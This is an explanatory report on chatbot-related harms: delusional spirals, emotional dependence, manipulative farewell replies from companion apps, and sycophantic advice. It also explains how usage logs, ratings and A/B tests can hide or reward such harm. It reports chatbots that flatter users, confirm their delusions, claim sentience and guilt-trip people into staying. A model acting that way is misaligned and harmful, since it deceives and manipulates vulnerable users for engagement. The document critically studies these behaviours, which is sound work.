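In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs from 19 users whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. Many of the users came from a support group, and journalists had already reported on some of them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers used a language model to check every message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot is sentient. On a sample, the model's labels matched the majority label from human coders about 78% of the time.

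For each message, the researchers counted how many more messages followed in the same conversation. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after expressions of friendship. When the chatbot described itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. Affection was often mutual, and the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so.

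Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may become more affectionate. Moore and colleagues say that their data fit either explanation. Staying in a long conversation is also different from deciding to come back the next day. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations supplied most of the messages.

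Researchers cannot use these logs of delusional spirals to estimate how often such spirals happen. All 19 users are in the study because someone believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The logs could look the same whether one heavy user in a hundred develops delusions or one in a million does. To estimate the rate, researchers would also need the logs of people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. The study probably also misses people who found the chatbot's claims strange and quit after a few days, because they had little harm to report, so it cannot show what share of people leave once a conversation goes wrong.

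For the same reason, the study cannot show that romantic messages are a warning sign. They may be just as common among people who enjoy romantic role-play and come to no harm.

### When a chatbot replaces other support

People find it harder to stop using a chatbot when they have no one else to talk to, and the chatbot could cause that isolation by making other people seem less appealing. Someone used to a chatbot that is always available and usually agrees may find friends more tiring, because friends are sometimes busy and sometimes disagree. That person may then see friends less and depend on the chatbot more.

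The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which reports the effect in its title. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice. Still, almost half preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them, and a choice made after three short conversations may not last.

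Kirk and colleagues' trial offers only weak support for displacement. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had used the chatbot only once, whereas the politics group was better off. The researchers interpret this as a missed benefit. But the emotional group missed the benefit of a different conversation with the same chatbot, so the result does not show that the chatbot replaced friends. The relationship-seeking versions also had no significant effect on social health, a measure that combined loneliness with contact with friends and family. Ten minutes of use a day for four weeks may be too little to disrupt a friendship.

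Other people's disapproval can isolate users as well. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, recruited from online communities about AI companions. Several described hostility when they told others about their companion. One received death threats after posting a screenshot of a conversation, and another, a therapist, was called "double-crazy" by their own support group. Eom and colleagues argue that such reactions stop users from discussing their experiences with outsiders who might help them judge whether the chatbot is harming them. Users then rely more on the chatbot and on other people who use one.

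Losing a sceptical friend would be a problem for anyone in the position of Chandra and colleagues' simulated user, who becomes deluded partly because all of their evidence comes from the chatbot. Such a friend is one of the few sources of evidence that the chatbot does not select. Public warnings about AI companions also need care, because shaming users could drive them away from the people best placed to help.

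### Replies that delay a goodbye

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye in ways that keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that between about 11% and 23% of conversations in three datasets contained a farewell, and that the share exceeded half among the longest conversations. People who say goodbye are therefore often those who have been most engaged.

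The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. A language model posed as the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbyes were emotionally manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, gave no such replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

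To see whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, choose a farewell and send it. Participants could then leave or stay for up to 10 more minutes. People who received an ordinary goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective reply, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before they left, led people to send 3.6 messages, though they still stayed for only 98 seconds on average. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is so large mainly because people who received an ordinary goodbye sent almost nothing.

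Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. Among a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, as though walking out would be rude. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked just as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not require much attachment.

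Manipulation could still limit itself if it made people quit the app. The researchers tested this by showing each of 1,137 people one of the replies and asking how strongly they intended to stop using such an app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 for a neutral reply and 74 for one in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and refused to let them go. For the "one more thing" reply, which delayed people most, the average was 43. That was not significantly different from the neutral reply's average, even though people rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative.

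These answers concern an imaginary app, and people may not do what they say they would. Delaying a goodbye is also very different from continuing to use an app for months. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but eventually lose many of their users, which suggests that these tactics do not keep most people from leaving. The tactics might matter more to someone who is already struggling to stop, but the experiments did not recruit such people.

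Some apps also appeal to users to stay when they try to delete their accounts. Shen and colleagues describe a Character.AI message that warned these users they would lose "the love that we shared". One user complained online that the message felt manipulative and might make children change their minds.

### Knowing about the harm and staying

Some people recognise that a chatbot is hurting them, want to stop, and still come back. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about chatbot addiction, of which 197 described symptoms. Of those 197, 55% described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% described conflict with work or other parts of life, 23% described a failed attempt to cut down, and about 19% described distress when they could not use it. Several people had deleted an app or an account and later returned.

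The entries also contain some evidence about what helps people stop. In 28 of them, people described trying to break the habit, often by deleting the app; 13 said it had helped and 15 said it had not. Finding a substitute seemed to work better for people hooked on role-play, 18 of 19 of whom said that hobbies or similar activities, such as writing stories, had helped. Among those who tried spending more time with other people, it helped all four who were attached to a companion but none of the three role-players. These numbers are tiny and come from people who chose to post, but they fit the idea that people find it easier to leave when something else meets the need the chatbot met.

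Shen and colleagues attribute the attraction to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get almost exactly what they want with very little effort. A person who uses a chatbot to escape from problems at school may neglect their schoolwork, which gives them more to escape from and leads them to use the chatbot more. Some of the posts fit this pattern, but the researchers did not measure whether use rose as problems grew.

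The companion users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed also knew about the risks. Some described themselves as emotionally dependent, and others called their chatbots "yes men". They kept using them and tried to manage the risk, for example by reminding themselves that they were talking to a language model or by asking for criticism. Some may have judged correctly that the benefits outweighed the harm. The researchers recruited only people who had used companions repeatedly or for a long time, so the interviews cannot show how many others had the same worries and left.

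Users can stay attached to a chatbot even after discovering that it was wrong. One user in Moore and colleagues' study suggested to the chatbot that it might have lied, then wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Such loyalty gives a friend a chance to make amends, but here it kept the user with a product that had misled them.

People who do leave one app may meet the same kind of harm on another. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues deleted a companion on the app Nomi.AI after two or three weeks because it kept introducing a sexual fetish they had not asked for, and they could not make it stop. They then met similar behaviour on other platforms.

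## How does this distort usage logs and engagement metrics?

Nobody knows how many of the people a chatbot harms stop using it, and how many stay and use it more. Harm to the same number of people can look trivial or alarming in the company's records, depending on which of them keep sending messages.

### Why message counts favour heavy users

A company that wants to know how often its users are in trouble might check a random sample of this week's messages. Each message is ten times as likely to come from someone who sends 100 a week as from someone who sends 10, and it cannot come from someone who quit last month. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling, because people appear in proportion to how many messages they send.

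Three numbers determine how large the distortion is:

- p is the share of all users whom the chatbot harms.
- s is the fraction of those harmed users who stay.
- k is the number of messages each of them sends for every one that an ordinary user sends.

Suppose the chatbot starts with N users, and that ordinary users all stay and send m messages each. The harmed users who stay number N × p × s, and together they send N × p × s × k × m messages. Everyone else sends N × (1 − p) × m. To find the harmed users' share, divide their messages by the total. N and m cancel, which leaves:

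share of messages from harmed users = psk / (psk + 1 − p)

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot harms 2% of its users. If 80% of the harmed users leave and the rest send as many messages as other users, harmed users supply 0.4% of messages. If they all stay and send ten times as many messages as other users, they supply 16.9%. The number of people harmed is the same in both cases, but measured by share of messages, the harm looks about forty times larger in the second.

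The message share equals the true share only when s × k is 1, for example when half of the harmed users leave and the other half send twice as many messages. So nobody can calculate the true share from messages alone. If 2% of messages come from harmed users, the chatbot could have harmed 2% of its users, with departures and heavy use cancelling out. It could also have harmed 0.2%, all of whom stayed and send ten times as many messages, or 10%, most of whom left.

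Some harmed users can also leave while others use the chatbot heavily. If 2% of users are harmed, 80% of them leave, and the rest send ten times as many messages as unharmed users, all of whom stay, then harmed users are 0.4% of current users and send 3.9% of messages. A company would put the harm at about a fifth of its true size if it counted current users, and at about twice its true size if it counted messages.

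### Users, conversations and messages

Conversations are a third thing to count, and they give a third answer. Suppose the harmed users in the invented example send ten times as many messages because they hold twice as many conversations, each five times as long. Their shares are then:

| What the harmed users do | Share of current users | Share of conversations | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
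| 80% leave, the rest use it normally | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 80% leave, the rest send ten times as many messages | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| All stay and send ten times as many messages | 2.0% | 3.9% | 16.9% |

Real companies cannot look up which users they have harmed, so they search for signs of trouble in what users write. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

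OpenAI's figures do not show whether people in crisis use ChatGPT more than others. The message shares are smaller than the user shares, but this does not mean that these people send fewer messages, because a person in a manic episode may also ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets, and those messages show no sign of mania. The share of messages that show a sign equals the share of users who show it, multiplied by how many messages those users send compared with the average user and by the fraction of their messages in which the sign appears. For psychosis and mania, the last two must multiply to about one seventh (0.01 divided by 0.07). The figures would fit users who send an average number of messages and show the sign in about one in seven of their messages, or users who send ten times the average and show it in about one in 70.

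The figures on suicide are even harder to compare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second definition is broader, so the ratio of the two figures would be meaningless.

A weekly figure also leaves the yearly figure uncertain. If the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly figure is also 0.07%. If they are different people each week, it could be as high as about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), assuming the user base stays the same. Neither figure includes anyone who had a crisis and stopped using ChatGPT before the count began.

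Automated searches for rare signs also make mistakes. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 7 in 10,000 users show a sign and the system flags all of them plus 7 others by mistake, half of its flags are wrong. Heavy users are more likely to be wrongly flagged because they write more messages that the system could misread.

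Long conversations cause a similar problem. Phang and colleagues searched conversations for emotional signs one message at a time and marked a whole conversation if any message in it showed the sign. They warn that this can produce false positives in long conversations, and they ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of messages, for example, it would flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of 100-message conversations, even if none contained anything emotional.

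Even a perfect count of these signs would not measure harm, because some of these people were ill before they used ChatGPT and some harms leave no sign in what people write.

### How concentrated is chatbot use?

How much the results of counting people and counting messages differ depends on how unequally people use chatbots. Use is very unequal in every published dataset, although most of these datasets come from unusual groups of people.

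In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whom they recruited through a website for paid online tasks. The median person had 60 conversations, but a minority had far more, which raised the average to about 162. The 530 people (42%) who had at least 30 conversations over at least a year supplied 78% of all conversations, about five times as many per person as the other participants.

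Use at work is also uneven. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), workers at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median worker.

The most extreme case is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free chatbot access in exchange for sharing their data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) reports that it contains 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had only one. Only 837 users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of these, about one in 8,800 of all WildChat users, accounted for 2.6% of all the conversations.

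Randomly sampling conversations overrepresents heavy users. The person behind a randomly chosen conversation has, on average, M + S²/M conversations, where M is the average per person and S is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ. Karnam and colleagues also collected ChatGPT histories from 300 regular users, who had 461 conversations on average with a standard deviation of 531. A random conversation from that group therefore comes from someone with about 1,070 conversations on average, more than twice the average per person. In WildChat, the average per person is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 248, so a random conversation comes from a user with about 34,000 on average.

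One person is unlikely to have held 34,000 conversations by hand. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which many people can share, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that much of its later traffic consisted of near-identical requests of the kind that software sends. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks or had extreme numbers of conversations, which eliminated 677,000 conversations. They also found that WildChat's users mostly resembled the most active users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream chatbot. Other researchers have used WildChat to train models and build tests for them, so its skew can affect those models and tests.

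However, heavy users are not necessarily harmed. In Hicke and Tomlinson's sample of about 12,000 Copilot users from 2024, people who used it on more days were more likely to ask for help with programming and professional writing, and less likely to make small talk. Oversampling heavy users of a general chatbot may therefore exaggerate the prevalence of office work more than that of distress.

There is only one rough clue to k for people who come to harm. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals had about 20,600 messages each in their logs, including the chatbot's replies. The 300 regular users who gave their histories to Karnam and colleagues had about 5,500 each, counted the same way. This suggests that k can be nearly 4 even compared with regular users. But Moore and colleagues' study probably missed people who came to harm and quit early, whose logs would be much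 shorter.

### Averages over active users

Companies often measure use per active user, which is total use divided by the number of people who used the product during a given period. This average can rise when people leave. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 users send 10 messages a week and the other 10 send 100. Together they send 1,900 messages, an average of 19 each. If 30 of the light users leave, the remaining 70 send 1,600 messages, an average of 22.9. The average has risen by 20% although nobody uses the chatbot more, and total use has fallen by 16%.

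A randomised test does not prevent this error. Suppose a company gives the old version to 100 such people and a new version to another 100, and the new version drives away 30 light users but changes nothing else. The new version looks better because its active users average 22.9 messages, compared with 19 for the old version. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but the new version affected who stayed, so the remaining users are no longer comparable. If the company instead averages over all 100 people assigned to each version, counting zero messages for those who left, the new version does worse, with 16 messages per person compared with 19.

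Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, took precautions of this kind when they studied ChatGPT in workplaces. They kept in their data the weeks when a firm had an active account but didn't use it, and for publicly traded companies they measured messages per employee as well as active users. They also separated growth among existing customers from the arrival of new ones. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for firms rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, but only about fourfold among firms that had joined by June 2025.

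OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than they did at first, but this figure is harder to interpret. The post compares each user's latest 28 days with their first 28, but does not say whether people who had stopped by then count as zero. If they do, the growth is real. If the average covers only people who were still active, departures could explain much of it. In the example above, the average would rise by 47% if 50 of the 90 light users left and everyone else's use stayed the same. Even if OpenAI compared each remaining person only with their own first month, the figure could still be inflated, because people whose use was fading would be more likely to have dropped out.

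New users can distort averages too. During the six months that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, the number of messages people sent per Copilot conversation rose by about half across all users. Yet among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days, the number fell over time. The overall rise came mainly from newcomers, who behaved differently from earlier users from the start. Anyone who saw only the average might have concluded that Copilot was drawing people into longer and longer conversations.

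Following the same people over time keeps newcomers from skewing the results, but people who leave can still skew them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 long-term users and found that the share of conversations in which they mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. However, software labelled these conversations, and a human reader agreed with only 35% of its "expressing" labels in a sample. The comparison also includes only people with at least a year of use, so it cannot show whether those who left early had also been confiding more in ChatGPT.

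Short tests also overrepresent heavy users, even if nobody quits. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, two thirds of whom are daily visitors. A longer test would soon include the remaining light users, but many products also have people who visit very rarely. Someone who visits about once a month has only a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test. Wang and colleagues proved that when such people are common, doubling the length of a test only halves the bias. In their simulation of a 14-day test, the usual method overstated the effect of a new feature by about 7%.

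Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the new version does not change how often people visit. They write that this holds for most tests in their experience, and suggest checking it by comparing the average number of active days in the two groups. But a chatbot that drives some people away or leads others to use it compulsively would violate the assumption. The check could miss this, because fewer visits by some people can offset more visits by others in the average.

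### Benefit and compulsion in the same numbers

A company can divide by the right number of people and still misread the result. In the earlier example, suppose the new version drives away 30 light users and leads the 10 heavy users to send 150 messages each instead of 100. The average across all 100 people rises from 19 to 21. The company would conclude that the new version succeeded, although almost a third of the people who tried it left and only the heavy users now use it more.

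The same harm can lower or raise a chatbot's message count, depending on whether the harmed users leave or send more messages. For the invented chatbot that harms 2% of its users, suppose that everyone would have sent the same number of messages without the harm. If 80% of the harmed users leave and the rest carry on as before, total messages fall by 1.6% and the average per active user stays the same. If all the harmed users stay and send ten times as many messages, both figures rise by 18%. A company that judged its chatbot by messages might overlook the harm in the first case, and in the second it would have a reason to keep whatever caused it.

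Return rates have the same weakness. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. The company was then preparing a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days of its release. That October, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company looks at whether people return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

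Usage logs could make people who crave conversations with a chatbot but no longer enjoy them look like satisfied customers, because return visits are closer to a measure of wanting than of liking. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Inferring satisfaction from return visits is still often reasonable, since people tend to abandon products that are useless to them. Someone who returns to a translation tool every day, for example, probably finds that it translates well.

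Message counts are ambiguous even when nobody is using the chatbot compulsively. A vague answer can lead to a follow-up question, so a worse chatbot may receive more messages. A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by suggesting what to do next. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period they studied. The increase was most noticeable after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Many of those suggestions may have been helpful, but an analyst can't tell which ones from the number of extra messages.

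Short tests make it harder to tell benefit from compulsion because the two may produce different patterns of use only later. The relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost most of their lead in engagement over the month, so a one-day test would have exaggerated their appeal. If a new version leads some people to use a chatbot heavily for three months and then quit in distress, a two-week test records only the increase in use.

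A longer test would eventually record those departures. It would still not detect the harm to people who are worse off but never leave, because each extra week of their use would count in the new version's favour.

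## How does this distort ratings and other feedback?

Ratings can record dissatisfaction that usage logs miss, because a user who is unhappy with a chatbot can click thumbs-down instead of leaving. Companies also use ratings in training, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew. But the people who give feedback may differ from those who don't, and even if every user rated every answer, people could still approve of answers that are bad for them.

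### Who gives feedback

Harmed users' share of ratings depends on how many messages they send and how often they rate one. In the invented example, the 2% of users whom the chatbot harms supply 16.9% of messages if they all stay and each send ten times as many as other users. If they also rate twice as often per message, they give 40 ratings (2 × 10 × 2) for every 98 from other users, or 29% of the total. If they rate half as often per message, their share is only 9.3%.

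Nobody has measured how often harmed users rate answers. There is better evidence that few users rate answers at all and that those who do are not typical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) write in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions, and that people give it far more often because something broke than because something delighted them. They cite one system that looked 34% satisfactory from its ratings, although an earlier publication on the same correction method estimated its true quality at about 83%. If that estimate is right, dissatisfied users were more than nine times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones.

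This bias makes a system look worse than it is, whereas in the invented example the danger is that harm looks like success. Both can happen at once, because if unhappy people rate more often, a company will hear more about harm that users resent but not about harm that they are pleased with.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of 563,612 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between October 2024 and November 2025. The monthly share rose from 75.7% to 83.6%, perhaps because the answers improved, but the raters may also have changed. Signs that a user was vulnerable became more common in rated conversations, and by the end of the period about 4% showed moderate signs.

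Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more comfortable talking about their troubles, or that more vulnerable people may have begun to give ratings. Better models could also produce this trend. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 ratings come from vulnerable users, and half of the other 960 disappear because people no longer need to complain about broken code. The vulnerable users' share rises from 4% to 7.7%, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

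Vulnerable users may well be over-represented among raters. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from December 2025, the researchers analysed 31,222 with moderate or severe signs of vulnerability. That is about 2% of the sample, half the share in rated conversations. But the researchers warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly, because people may choose to rate conversations that went unusually well or badly.

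### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues mainly set out to find conversations that could leave people with less control over their own lives, and they looked for three kinds of risk. A chatbot can distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against them. It can replace the user's moral judgement, as when someone asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts the chatbot's answer. It can also take over personal decisions, for example by writing a breakup message that the user sends word for word.

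The researchers measured only the potential for these distortions, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards. A patient who relies on a doctor's judgement runs a similar risk but usually comes to no harm. So a high score for potential is a reason for concern, but it does not show that the conversation hurt anyone.

To estimate how common such conversations are, they used the 1.5 million from December. One language model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" that should have been "mild" would pass.

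Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. When the chatbot distorted beliefs, it was usually by agreeing with what the user already thought and seldom by inventing facts.

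To study approval and trends over time, the researchers used rated conversations, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary ones. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. The pattern held across subject areas, so it is not explained merely by people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

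They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Approval was again above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their own values. Examples from the December conversations help explain the difference. Users who had come to believe in conspiracies thanked the chatbot with phrases such as "you've opened my eyes", and most still believed in them at the end of the conversation. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Users who had sent messages written by the chatbot to partners or relatives often regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

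This suggests that ratings can reveal harm that users notice, such as a relationship lost over a badly judged message, but not harm that by its nature goes unnoticed, such as a new false belief.

The method itself produces part of this contrast, however. The researchers often recognised a harmful action by the user's regret, and users who express regret are bound to give worse ratings. The researchers recognised a false belief by signs that the user had accepted it, which often included gratitude. The results therefore show that ratings follow the user's opinion of the conversation, as almost any rating would, but not how many users were harmed without noticing. Regret can also come too late to affect the rating. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a draft message, sends it and loses a friend may never go back to change it.

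Above-average approval also does not prove that users prefer distorting answers. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may be for 20 useful replies and not for the one that confirmed a delusion. There is also no alternative answer to compare, and someone who received sympathy and a false reassurance might have rated sympathy and the truth even higher. Sharma and colleagues point out both limits, but argue that if users found these distortions obvious and unpleasant, the ratings would probably show it.

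They also tested whether subjects became more popular in months when conversations about them were riskier. For mental health and psychology, the correlation between the subject's monthly share of rated conversations and its monthly rate of distortion potential was 0.92, while for software development it was −0.92. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise together will be strongly correlated. Over the 14 months, distortion potential rose in general, while personal subjects became more common and software became less so. The researchers also note that a positive correlation could appear even if users disliked distortion in every subject but minded it less in some.

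### Does a reward model discourage these answers?

Companies rarely train a chatbot on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which they call a preference model. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such a model could offset users' approval of distorting answers by giving those answers low scores.

The researchers had a language model write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a request that might draw a bad answer, such as a plea to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw one. Claude then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model judged whether each answer supported the distortion. The researchers then selected the answer that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets. If the reward model scored distorting answers lower, they should be selected less often as the sets grew.

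The share of distorting answers barely changed in either direction. The reward model did not favor these answers the way user ratings seem to, but it did not discourage them either, even when better answers were available. The prompts were artificial and selected to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in normal use.

It is also debatable whether all of these answers were bad. In one example, a tired user who has not eaten by the afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both answers tell the user to eat and then return to work. The one labelled as supporting distortion gives orders, while the other leaves the decision to the user by asking what sounds doable. The reward model scored the orders 0.838 and the gentler answer −0.139. Many people would also prefer the orders, since the user had asked for a decision and the stakes were low. Sharma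 and colleagues acknowledge that their judge was noisy and sometimes judged identical advice differently depending on whether the chatbot had added a phrase like "you know best".

### An experiment with sycophantic advice

In an experiment, researchers can give similar people different answers and so make the comparison that the Claude ratings lack. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026).

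The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. When users asked for advice, the models did so 49% more often than people on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature.

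The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

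People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated the replies more highly. The table compares them with people who received non-sycophantic replies.

| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

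Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones.

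Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the replies must have caused these differences. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than the Claude ratings are that people can approve of an answer because of the same feature that misleads them. But participants gave their ratings before they could see how the conflict turned out, and people who say they would return may not do so.

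It is also less clear that the replies did harm in the real conflicts, because no outsider judged who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, and some relationships may not have been worth repairing. In the imagined disputes, the community had already judged that the person was in the wrong, but no real relationship was at stake.

Participants seem not to have recognised the flattery. They rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, according to a news article on the research (Stanford, 2026). The sycophantic one rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, says that people know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that it makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a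 person had, but it changed their judgement just as much.

### Harmful compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the researcher Ben Tappin praises the study as a test of more against less sycophantic AI, but objects that it does not show that sycophantic chatbots make people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who did not consult a chatbot about a quarrel would probably have talked to a friend or a spouse. Friends take sides too, and may even be more sycophantic than the chatbot. The study's human comparison came from strangers on the internet and advice columnists, who have no reason to spare anyone's feelings.

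The comparison chatbot was also unusual. In one experiment, the researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would have sought advice from such a chatbot outside the study.

Whether a chatbot seems to help can depend on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, while YouTube and sitting alone did not reduce it. So the chatbot looks helpful to someone who would otherwise have watched videos, but unremarkable to someone who would have had company. It might look harmful to someone who would have seen a close friend, but the researchers did not test that.

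Cheng and colleagues have answered a similar criticism. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences but questions the study's methods. Meng argues that the human comparisons may not reflect real social life, because people are likely to be sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

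In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human comparison is ideal, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They compared chatbots with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute because users often regard chatbots as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They write that it is still an open question whether friends would agree with the user more or less than a chatbot does. This is a reasonable defence of how they measured sycophancy, but it does not show that people would have been better off without the chatbot.

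Tappin's objection matters less for ratings. A company that uses ratings to choose between two versions of a chatbot is comparing one chatbot with another, as the experiment did, rather than with a friend the user might have called. The harsh comparison chatbot is still a problem, because participants may have marked it down for condemning them more than they rewarded the other for flattering them. The gap in ratings might be much smaller between a flattering answer and one that was sympathetic but honest. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

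### Users who complain about flattery

Many users dislike sycophancy when they notice it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users complained about replies that opened with praise for an ordinary question. Others tested the chatbot with deliberately bad business ideas, and it approved of them all. One user lost all motivation for a project after realising that their confidence in it rested on flattery.

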